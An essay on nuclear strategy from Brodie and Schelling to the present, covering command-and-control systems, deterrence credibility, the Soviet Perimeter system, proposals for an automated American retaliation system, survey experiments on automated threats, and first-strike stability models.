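# Nuclear Strategy from the Cold War to a Multipolar Era, and What AI Changes

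## Nuclear forces, command systems and the question of continuity

Nuclear strategy is the study of how states arrange their nuclear weapons, what they threaten to do with them, and how they avoid having to carry out those threats. Its central idea is deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening a response that would do the other side more harm than the action is worth to it. American strategists, including Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, developed most of the field's vocabulary in the two decades after 1945, with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and some of their armed forces are adding artificial intelligence to the systems used to detect attacks and advise commanders. Whether AI undermines these ideas or only extends the long history of computers in nuclear command depends largely on how the weapons and command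 systems work.

### Forces and targets

States keep nuclear weapons ready in four main ways. An intercontinental missile in a silo, a hardened underground shaft, can launch within minutes of an order, and nobody can recall it. But the silo never moves, so an opponent with satellites knows exactly where it is. A mobile launcher, usually a heavy truck, lacks the silo's hardened protection but can drive away. A ballistic-missile submarine patrols out of sight under the ocean, though commanders may struggle to reach it by radio in a war. Bombers are slow and easy to destroy on the ground, but they are the only option a leader can recall after launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that strategists consider mobile launchers and submarines the most survivable of these forces. They provide most of a state's second-strike capability, the ability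 to retaliate after absorbing a first strike, which is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them.

A state's choice of targets matters as much as its choice of weapons. Counterforce means targeting the opponent's nuclear forces and their command, and it is much harder than the alternative of targeting cities and industry. Suppose a country has 100 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 of them. Even after such a successful attack, the remaining five can still destroy five cities, which do not move and can be hit without much accuracy. An attacker therefore has to find and hit nearly all of the opponent's weapons at nearly the same moment, because the defender needs only a few to retaliate.

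The defender also has to choose when to fire back. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) describes three options for the United States: launching on confirmed warning of a large attack, after the first detonations, or after the whole attack has landed. The first option, launch on warning, would save the silo missiles, but leaders would have to act on sensor reports alone. American plans contain elements of all three, and Washington deliberately leaves opponents unsure which it would follow.

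### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, procedures and links through which a state monitors its nuclear weapons and orders or withholds their use. By Shanahan's count, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. The design must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, two demands that are in tension. The American chain is the best documented and runs roughly as follows.

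Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a missile's exhaust soon after liftoff, and ground radars detect the missile itself later in its flight. Officers then judge whether the signals amount to an attack. American practice is to seek two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because a fault or misleading light that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. As the evidence becomes stronger, more senior people join a series of conferences, ending with the president.

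The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. He proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses a plan the military has prepared in advance or an option planners have adapted to the crisis. Staff then turn the choice into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and send it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. The crews who receive the message check it against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must act together, and most weapons have an electronic lock that must be opened before they will arm.

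All of these steps have to fit into the warning time, which Hays puts at as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles fired from nearby submarines. The president has to decide in whatever time the other steps leave. Even so, designers made some steps slow on purpose. The locks, the paired operators and the old organisational split between the command that watched for attacks and the command that held the bombers and missiles all exist to add a human check and a delay that can stop a mistake.

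### Three things called automation

In September 2025, Mishra and Reiner wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. The same month, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. The two statements look incompatible in large part because "AI" covers at least three technologies with different histories.

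The oldest method is the hand-written rule, in which programmers tell the computer which flag to raise when a signal has certain properties. The same input always produces the same output, and an engineer can trace why. The American SAGE air-defence network, begun in the early 1950s, used large computers to turn radar data into aircraft tracks. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, whose construction started in 1957, filtered cluttered radar returns automatically, and from 1970 Defense Support Program satellites did the same with infrared signals. Mishra and Reiner report that early-warning systems still use rules to identify launches and trajectories, then pass the results to human operators for validation. Rules fail when something happens that their programmers did not foresee. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 came from a system that used no machine learning.

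Machine learning means building software by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. It suits problems in which people can recognise a pattern but cannot spell it out, such as picking out a vehicle in a satellite photograph. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The weak point for nuclear warning is the training data. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that nobody has a large record of nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train warning software on simulations. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, is less worried in his essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), because decades of observed missile launches do exist.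 Software can learn from test flights what one missile looks like, but not what the opening of a nuclear war looks like, which is what the officers in the conference have to judge.

Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on text, and they can answer questions, summarise, plan and advise. They are the newest of the three to military work and, unlike the other two, have no fixed task. A language model will attempt whatever task its user types in, whereas a radar filter does only one job.

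| Link in the chain | Hand-written rules | Machine learning | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Filter radar and infrared signals | Separate launches from clutter; predict equipment faults | Little direct use |
| Assessment | Match a track to a missile trajectory | Fuse many sensors; compare with past launches | Summarise intelligence about the opponent's intentions |
| Decision | Retrieve prepared plans | Estimate the results of each option | Answer a leader's questions; draft and compare options |
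| Order | Format and route the message | Find working routes through a damaged network | Little use: the message is a short fixed code |
| Launch | Check codes; release locks | Reassign a target when a missile fails | Little use: the task is verification |

The right-hand column is the most speculative. Still, language models fit best at assessment and decision, where people read, talk and argue. They can also affect this work without anyone installing them in the command system. Shanahan worries more about a model outside that system than one inside it. An analyst might use the model to prepare a routine estimate, which then feeds into a briefing for a leader who does not know that software shaped it. He also judged the models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for such work. That judgment may soon be out of date, but even much better models could still influence leaders in the way he describes.

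### First, second and third nuclear ages

Writers on nuclear strategy often divide the period since 1945 into nuclear ages. The first is the Cold War, when two superpowers faced each other. The second usually begins with the Soviet collapse, after which the main worry was the spread of the bomb to new states, especially in Asia, and perhaps to terrorists. Many authors now think a third has begun.

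Authors disagree about when the second nuclear age began and ended. An article that the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP (2025) republished dates it from 1991 to 2014, while an essay from the consultancy SMA ends it in the late 2010s. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Structure of the Second Nuclear Age* (2003) treated it as something American policy was still trying to prevent, a dozen years after most authors say it began.

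Definitions of the third nuclear age vary more than its dates, and the differences matter more. ISYP (2026), a network of young scholars in the Pugwash movement, describes the age as a mixture of new strategic weapons, more competing powers and growing arsenals. Futter (2021), in *Towards a Third Nuclear Age*, stresses better sensing, precise conventional missiles and digital systems, together with the decay of arms control. The Belfer Center's *Strategic Stability and the Onset of a Third Nuclear Age*, the announcement of a seminar by Benjamin Zala, emphasizes conventional forces that can threaten an opponent's nuclear ones. Defining the third age by its technology partly assumes that new technology marks a break with the past, so the labels are useful for dating but are poor evidence that a break has occurred.

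### Break or continuation

Hays, a former Pentagon space-policy adviser, argues that AI marks a break with the past. He recounts the automation of the 1950s to the 1970s in detail, then writes that today's advances are "of an entirely different order of speed and scope". He gives two reasons. First, software that predicts an opponent's moves might recommend striking first before political leaders have had time to consider it. Second, the American military certifies each nuclear command system as a closed, end-to-end whole, a method poorly suited to networks of commercial satellites and software that learns. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds the problem of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which is likely to be worst in leaders under stress.

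Long argues that AI would continue existing practice. Aids to nuclear decision-making are as old as the weapons, and the American president already has one, a binder known as the Black Book. Moving its pages to a tablet would change little. The tablet could then gain links to databases, then software that predicts what the president is looking for, and then software that recommends a course of action with its pros and cons, as human advisers do. Each step would look reasonable after the one before. Even handing over the launch has a precedent in Perimetr, a semi-automated Soviet system that, once activated and under set conditions, could enable retaliation without further word from the leadership. Long thinks the added risk of a false alarm from AI in warning systems is probably modest compared with the risk in today's half-automated arrangements. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear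 War, but Humans Might* quotes a study that makes a similar point, that nuclear command has long involved "automation but not autonomy".

Long and Hays disagree less than it seems. They tell the same history, and Long himself considers the later steps in his sequence relatively risky and urges considerable caution about them. He shows that no single step is revolutionary, but many small steps can still add up to a large change. Hays shows that certification and political control will be harder, but he does not show that deterrence will stop working.

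Horowitz takes a position between them. He thinks there is too little evidence to settle the question empirically, and that the answer will differ between countries because a state has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI the more confident it is that its forces would survive a first strike. That is plausible, and it shifts the focus from the software to the conditions in which states adopt it.

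### A yardstick: five premises

Calling AI a break with the inherited framework or a continuation of it means little without specifying what would count as a break. The test we use here is our own, not a doctrine of any author named above. We assume the framework rests on five premises, each of which earlier technology or earlier crises had already strained.

1. **Some retaliatory force survives any first strike.** Missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads strained this premise in the 1970s, because one attacking missile could then threaten several silos. Submarines at sea kept it true.
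2. **Leaders have time to judge a warning.** Bombers took hours to arrive and missiles take half an hour or less. The superpowers responded with better radars and satellites, and the United States added the requirement that two kinds of sensor agree.
3. **Identifiable people decide and can hold back.** During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Hays recounts, members of President Kennedy's crisis committee felt at times that they were losing control over American nuclear forces. Electronic locks and tighter procedures followed.
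4. **Each side can read the other's forces and signals.** The same crisis showed how slowly messages passed between Moscow and Washington, and the two governments set up the hotline.
5. **Limits can be counted and checked.** Satellites that photographed silos made it possible to verify limits on missiles without trusting the other side's word.

AI continues the pattern of earlier technologies where it strains one of these premises, and breaks from that pattern where it removes one. In all five cases, governments restored the premise well enough by changing forces, procedures or agreements, with burdens they were willing to accept. A premise is removed, rather than strained, if AI damages it and no such change is within reach.

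The answer may differ by country. The same search software may affect a country with a dozen submarines very differently from one with a few dozen truck-mounted missiles. Changes other than AI also put pressure on the premises. Greitens (2026), in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability*, observes that Cold War ideas of stability assumed two sides deterring each other, whereas there are now nine nuclear powers, and that the arms control frameworks of that era have collapsed. So when AI appears to break a premise, we should also ask whether that premise would hold without AI.

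## Deterrence and the credibility of threats, including automated ones

Bernard Brodie was a naval theorist at Yale when the first atomic bomb fell on Japan in August 1945. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he stopped studying sea power within days and began a book on the new weapon. In its most famous chapter, *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), he wrote that the main purpose of the American military had until then been to win wars, and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

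He reasoned that the bomb made surprise attacks more advantageous, so a country that could use it without fear of retaliation in kind would be tempted to attack. The first step in American security was therefore to guarantee that the United States could still hit back with atomic bombs after an attack. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2012) quotes, he conceded that the bomb might deter direct aggression against great powers without preventing the political crises that generally lead to war.

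Brodie's advice was about the ability to retaliate. Willingness became the harder problem once the Soviet Union had bombs too, because an American president who carried out a nuclear threat could expect to lose American cities in return. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), who model nuclear crises with game theory, define a threat as a response rule whose threatened action hurts both the side making the threat and its target. If carrying out the threat would be suicidal, a sensible leader would back down at the last moment, and the opponent knows this. A threat is credible only if the target believes there is a real chance the other side will carry it out.

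### Schelling on commitment and risk

The economist Thomas Schelling approached the problem through ordinary bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so the buyer cannot talk him down to $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see that. The buyer has gained bargaining power by giving up a choice. Schelling called this commitment, and it works only if the other side learns of it and believes it is binding.

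Governments commit themselves in weaker ways, by making public promises that would be embarrassing to break or by allowing junior commanders to fire under certain conditions. The usual comparison is with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees him do it.

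No president can completely give up the ability to back down, and Schelling's other answer does not require it. He called it the threat that leaves something to chance and gave it a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980). *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his illustration of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in just to end the danger. Similarly, a leader in a nuclear crisis can deliberately put forces on alert or let a small clash continue, though he would never choose the war that might follow. This is brinkmanship, and it favours the side willing to run more risk. Dixit and colleagues built a numerical model of the Cuban Missile Crisis along these lines, and their results suggest that the two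 sides came very close to the brink.

Brinkmanship works only if events can slip out of leaders' control. A policy roundtable from RJISSF, a forum for security scholars, identifies the strong possibility of inadvertent war as the assumption on which it rests. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2022) object that much of the chance in a crisis comes from the leaders themselves, through their tolerance for risk and their self-control under stress, and that human emotions do not always work as the theory of rational bargaining expects. They also point out that, unless someone has built a doomsday machine, a person still has to choose to fire.

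A threat is hardest to make credible when it protects somebody else. Extended deterrence is a promise to use nuclear weapons, if necessary, to defend an ally. A Soviet leader could believe that the United States would retaliate for the destruction of Chicago, but he had more reason to doubt that it would risk Chicago for Hamburg. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, questioned whether Washington would "trade New York for Paris", and France built its own weapons. The United States answered such doubts partly by stationing troops in Europe. The small American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack. As Schelling explained in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, it was there because its soldiers' deaths would make it impossible for Washington to stay out of the war.

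The historical evidence on nuclear threats is mixed. In a 2014 statistical study cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser found that countries with a defence pact with a nuclear state were less often the target of violent disputes. In 2017, Fuhrmann and Sechser concluded that nuclear weapons have little coercive use beyond self-defence. These findings are consistent if a standing promise to defend a border is easier to believe than a threat meant to make another country give something up.

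### A worked example

Suppose a challenger wants part of the territory of a defender's ally, and the defender threatens a nuclear strike in response. The challenger values the territory at V, would suffer damage D from the strike, and thinks the defender will carry out the threat with probability p. It gives way when the expected damage, p × D, exceeds V. If V is 5 and D is 100, the threat works only when the challenger puts p above 5%. If the challenger puts p at 2% when the defender's leader decides whether to strike and at 10% when a machine does, handing the decision to the machine makes the threat work.

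But a machine that can fire without a leader's order can also fire by mistake. Let q be the chance of a false trigger during the crisis, and suppose that the defender, too, values the territory at 5 and would lose 100 in a nuclear exchange. If q is 1%, the defender accepts an expected loss of 1 to keep territory worth 5, but if q is 6%, the expected loss is greater than the territory's value.

A high q also weakens the threat, because a challenger that gives way is still exposed to the defender's faulty machine. Giving way reduces the damage it can expect to suffer by only (p − q) × D, so the danger presses the challenger to comply only to the extent that complying reduces that danger.

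| Who decides | Risk of a strike if the challenger goes ahead (p) | Risk if it gives way (q) | Expected damage avoided by giving way | What the challenger does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 2% | 0% | 2 | Goes ahead |
| Reliable machine | 10% | 1% | 9 | Gives way |
| Error-prone machine | 10% | 6% | 4 | Goes ahead |

The bottom row shows the worst outcome for everyone. The defender loses the territory, and both sides run a 10% risk of nuclear war. A defender can lower q by switching the machine off as soon as the challenger retreats, but a machine that is easy to switch off is a weaker commitment.

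Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, had taken this line of thought to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a computer, connected to sensors all over the United States, that would destroy all human life if an enemy took a specified action, such as exploding a certain number of nuclear bombs on American soil. He then proposed that a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe against accidents and controllable. His doomsday machine could meet most of these criteria very well. In the terms of the example, p is close to 100% and D is as large as it can be.

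Kahn still rejected the machine because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed for any reason, it would kill too many people, too automatically, with no chance to stop or bargain. Kahn wanted readers to notice that almost nobody wanted such a machine, though anyone who thinks a more certain and more terrible threat is always better ought to want one. Even a very small q is too large when D includes the defender's own population and everyone else's.

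### Perimeter and the North Korean law

Perimetr, the semi-automated Soviet system that Long cites as a precedent, has some resemblance to Kahn's machine. In English it is usually spelled Perimeter, and its informal name is Dead Hand. The accounts in Schwartz and Horowitz, in Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and in Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, agree on most of the sequence:

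1. Someone switches the system on, presumably in a crisis.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still reach the political leadership or the General Staff.
4. If nobody answers, it treats the leaders as dead and passes launch authority to officers in a deep bunker, three of them in Field's account.
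5. Small command rockets take off and fly across the country, transmitting the launch order to the missiles that are left.

Sources disagree about how much the officers mattered. In the sequence above they hold the final decision, so the machine mainly transfers authority. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), by the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin, follows the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote that the system became "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. Their later article describes the launch of the command rockets as following directly from lost contact and mentions no officers. Reiner and Wehsener, writing in War on the Rocks (2019), thought the system less ominous than it sounds. Horowitz reports disagreement even over whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, while Lowther and McGiffin cite a former commander of Russia's missile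 forces who described it as improved and working. Some of the evidence comes from interviews with former Soviet officials in the early 1990s and does not settle the matter, though most accounts have a person at the end of the chain.

Perimeter also served a different purpose from the threats in Schelling's theory. Leaders who trust that their forces will retaliate even if they themselves are killed have less reason to launch on warning, and can wait to see whether the attack is real. The system could serve that purpose in secret, but it could not deter an opponent who didn't know it existed, a problem shown in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build a secret doomsday machine. Lowther and McGiffin write that after Washington learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If so, the system had some deterrent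 effect once it was discovered.

North Korea has publicly threatened automatic retaliation, whereas the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. A law that North Korea's parliament passed in September 2022 gives the country's leader sole authority over nuclear weapons. Under the law, if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance. The obvious audience is South Korea, which has said openly since 2016 that it would strike the North's leadership in response to a nuclear attack. The law does not mention computers. "Automatically" could mean software, but it could just as well mean officers with standing orders to fire if they lose contact with Pyongyang. The law doesn't prove that any such mechanism exists, and outsiders have little means of checking.

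### Experiments on automated threats

No state is known to have used an automated launch system to get its way in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments in Britain instead of studying historical cases. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still under Vladimir Putin and invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. All respondents first read that Putin has warned NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, without explicitly threatening to use nuclear weapons.

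Respondents then read a second version, in which Putin said that Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such action. Some respondents read that the decision remained with Putin, while others read that he had announced that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both cases British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated case they also confirmed that the system was on.

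The researchers ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they surveyed 800 members of the public, about 400 for each kind of threat. In February 2024 they surveyed about 1,060 more and made the test harder by removing a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024 they gave the harder version to 117 members of parliament, each of whom read both threats in random order.

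Explicit threats affected the public more than a vague warning did. In the first survey, 35% thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat, automated or not. Support for crossing Putin's red line fell from 54% to 45%. When a machine rather than Putin would decide, respondents put the chance of a Russian strike 12.3 percentage points higher, and the share strongly opposed to crossing the line was 20% rather than 10.9%. In the second survey, automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

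The members of parliament reacted differently. They put the chance of a Russian strike at about the same level whether Putin decided (38.5%) or a machine did (39.1%), yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody can bargain with, or may have felt that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down to a machine.

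Neither result fits the simple calculation well. The first survey also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line, which is q in the example. Automation raised that estimate by more than 13 points, about as much as it raised the estimate of p. On average, then, respondents thought complying would reduce the risk no more under automation than under Putin's control, yet automation still made them more reluctant to fight. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could itself push a target to back down. That makes sense only if people expect the danger to end once they comply, or if they do not make this calculation at all. The politicians also seem to have needed a risk far above 5% to be deterred. After the vague warning, they put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 34%, and their average answer still leaned towards military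 action.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe their effects as meaningful but modest, and many respondents did not change their views. Respondents also faced no consequences for their answers about Estonia, and few of the MPs would take part in a cabinet's decision. The biggest limitation is that the survey presented the machine's existence and operation as confirmed facts, which a real government would have to establish for itself. No state would hand over the source code of its launch system, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. And if automation brings an advantage, a state has a reason to claim it has automated without taking the risk of doing so. The driver in the game of chicken can show everyone the steering wheel lying on the road, but software can have a hidden off switch. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat does not need to be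 believed with certainty, and that claims of this kind may be more plausible from autocrats who do not trust their own officers. Both points are fair, and the effect would probably be smaller in a real crisis than in the survey rather than disappear.

The scenario also shows that AI could extend automated threats beyond Perimeter's retaliation for nuclear attack to cover ordinary military moves, where mistakes would be much more common. Soviet sensors had to detect a nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground and leaves radiation. The Russian system in the experiment would have to distinguish strike aircraft on their way to help Estonia from aircraft on a patrol or an exercise. It would be hard to write rules for this by hand, but machine learning might work some of the time.

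Horowitz doubts that many governments will be tempted, because leaders generally avoid limiting their own choices about escalation and want control over the use of nuclear weapons. He and Schwartz think the most likely exceptions are states that fear losing their leaders in a sudden strike, and states that are losing a conventional war and have little else to bargain with.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

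Lowther and McGiffin want automation for the first of these reasons. They argue that new weapons are shortening a warning time that is already half an hour or less. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and a stealthy one might go unnoticed until it hits. If such weapons destroyed the command system, the president might be unable to order retaliation, and an enemy who expected this might be tempted to attack.

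They consider three other remedies. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a surprise attack, for instance by moving missiles from silos to trucks and trains, but it would have to accept the deaths from the first strike and perhaps the loss of its leaders. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they call antithetical to American values but perhaps preferable to destruction. Or it could place its own fast weapons near Russia and China, hoping to frighten them into arms control. The remaining option is an AI-based command system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand and direct the forces. Unlike Perimeter, it would not have to wait for a nuclear explosion. They admit that AI is "no panacea", partly because it would lack real nuclear wars to learn from.

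Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* filled in the details. In peacetime, a new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind him of his choice when a real attack came. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. He could switch from manual to automatic in a crisis and tell the adversary that he had done so. As a safeguard, several algorithms of different design would have to agree at each step, and any disagreement would bring in a human.

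Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputes the premise in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). Hypersonic glide vehicles are slower than ordinary intercontinental missiles over long distances, so they give leaders more time. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast have threatened Washington for decades. He argues that the new Russian weapons are meant to get past missile defences, as Putin himself has said. O'Brien also doubts that a machine could cope with the information available in a war, which is less certain than the position of pieces in Go because enemies feed false data to sensors and destroy the ones they can reach. He would rather spend money on mobile command posts and on restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft.

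Horowitz had already used his argument about survivable forces against the proposal in a 2019 interview with Field, saying that a country sure it can retaliate later does not have to decide in six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means somebody has already suffered a first one. That is true, but automation would not save the victims of the first strike either, because even fast retaliation does not stop missiles that are already on their way.

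The worked example suggests a further reason for doubt. Automation helps most when a threat is hard to believe, as when a state demands territory or promises to risk its own destruction for an ally. Few people doubt that the United States would retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own cities. If an enemy already puts the chance of retaliation at 90%, raising it to 95% does not change his decision, but the state that automates takes on the full risk of a false trigger. Lowther and McGiffin would answer that the 90% is out of date, because the president may be dead before he can give the order. But submarines at sea would survive him and would lack only an order from someone entitled to give it. Britain deals with this by having each prime minister write a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, to be opened if the government has been destroyed. O'Brien mentions this as an option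 for the United States.

Requiring several algorithms to agree is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Programs of different design can still make the same mistake if they learned from the same simulated attacks and draw on the same sensors. If they disagree, the decision goes back to a person, who will face an ambiguous case with even less time left. The manual mode is easier to defend. A president who had thought through his options in peacetime would be better prepared than one who has never taken part in an exercise, as Lowther and McGiffin say is true of presidents today. He could prepare this way without giving any machine the power to launch.

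## Strategic stability and the disputes over what it means

Strategic stability, in its narrowest sense, means that no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first. Without it, two countries that can both make believable nuclear threats are still in danger of a war that neither wants. If firing first gives a large advantage, each side has to worry that the other will fire, and that worry is a reason to fire. American officials and scholars have named strategic stability as a main goal of nuclear policy since the 1960s, but they have never agreed on what else the term includes.

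### Wohlstetter's delicate balance

In the late 1950s most Western commentators thought that two sides with hydrogen bombs would deter each other automatically. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle. Albert Wohlstetter, a colleague of Kahn's at RAND, thought the belief in automatic deterrence was wishful. His paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) rebutted an example by the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that aggression would appeal only to a madman even if the Soviets had ten thousand missile warheads and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers.

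Rovere had assumed that the ten bombs would arrive. Wohlstetter put the chance of one of the bombers surviving the attack at about one in a million, even if they were kept at ten separate bases in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater. A single old bomb dropped from an outdated aircraft could destroy a great many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground, so a country could match its opponent weapon for weapon and still fail to deter an attack. Wohlstetter insisted that deterrence depends on the ability to strike second, not first.

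He listed six hurdles such a force has to clear. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy targets the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. The attacker can study all six and pick the one where the force is weakest. Fixing a problem at one hurdle tends to create a problem at another. For example, scattering weapons and loosening control over them helps them survive but makes an accident more likely. Each new base also costs far more than the extra weapon the enemy needs to hit it.

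In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans had feared, so the balance in those years was probably less delicate than Wohlstetter thought. His distinction between striking first and striking second outlasted his forecast.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Wohlstetter worried mainly about a deliberate Soviet attack, whereas Schelling, a few months earlier, had started from the possibility of a war that nobody wanted. *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, by the historian of science Benjamin Wilson (2019), describes the setting. By late 1957 the US Air Force was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert so that they could escape a surprise attack, and it accepted that some would take off on false alarms. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked what would happen if Soviet bombers took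 off in response. The two fleets might meet over the Arctic, and each side would conclude that war had begun.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling illustrated the problem with a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the homeowner is about to, and the homeowner may shoot because he knows the burglar may think so.

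Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, calculated how likely an enemy attack must seem before striking first looks better than waiting. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), if we count the absence of war as zero, let S be a country's loss if the enemy strikes first, and F its loss if it strikes first itself. F is not zero, because the victim can retaliate with its surviving weapons. If leaders believe that the chance of being attacked is q, their expected loss is q × S if they wait and F if they strike. Striking looks better once q is greater than F/S, a threshold Ellsberg called the critical risk.

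| Loss if struck first (S) | Loss if one strikes first (F) | Threshold (F/S) | What leaders would have to believe before striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 95% | An attack is almost certain |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | An attack is more likely than not |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | There is a one-in-five chance of an attack |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones, but they show why strategists care so much about protecting weapons. If a first strike would leave the enemy almost unable to retaliate, as in the bottom row, even a modest suspicion that the enemy is about to attack is enough to favor striking first. Ellsberg pointed out that a strike could then look like a rational response to the ambiguous signals that every warning system occasionally produces. AI could lower F by helping a country find and destroy more of its opponent's weapons, or raise q by making its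 leaders believe an attack is coming.

A country can also endanger itself by adding weapons. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put unprotected medium-range missiles at fixed sites in Europe. They would add little to American retaliation, because a Soviet first strike could destroy them. But they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviets. If the Soviet S rose from 100 to 150 while F stayed at 60, the Soviet threshold would fall from 60% to 40%. The Soviets would also have more reason to expect an American attack, because the missiles would make striking first more attractive to Washington. The United States deployed missiles of this kind in Britain, Italy and Turkey around that time.

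The two-number version treats an all-out attack as the only alternative to waiting, and it assumes a single decision-maker who knows F and S and cannot learn more by waiting an hour. It leaves out allies, third countries and a leader's horror at killing millions of people. It also assumes that nothing is lost if there is no nuclear war, whereas Ellsberg's full version allows for such losses. Suppose a leader who waits expects to lose 40 even without a nuclear war, perhaps because he is losing a conventional one. The threshold then falls from 60% to (60 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 33%, although neither side's weapons have changed. Ellsberg described his scheme as only "a machine for asking useful questions".

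The threshold also doesn't explain where the fear comes from. Schelling at first failed to show how two rational players could frighten each other step by step. In his game in *The Strategy of Conflict*, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player has some known chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness. When that chance is 20% on both sides, both hold back, but when it is 80% on one side, both attack at once. Schelling found no gradual buildup of fear between these outcomes, because players who know the basic risks either already have enough reason to attack or have nothing further to fear.

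Schelling got the spiral only in his other model, which replaced deliberate decisions with nervous reactions. In it, each side keeps adjusting the sensitivity of its warning system. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. The opponent sees the greater danger and makes its own system more sensitive. Suppose, in a simplified version, that each side starts with a 1% chance of attacking by mistake and adds half of the other side's chance. Both then settle at 2%. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 10%. If each adds all of it, they never settle, and the risk climbs until war breaks out. He called the balance stable when the two sides' reactions were weak enough for the risk to settle down again after a shock.

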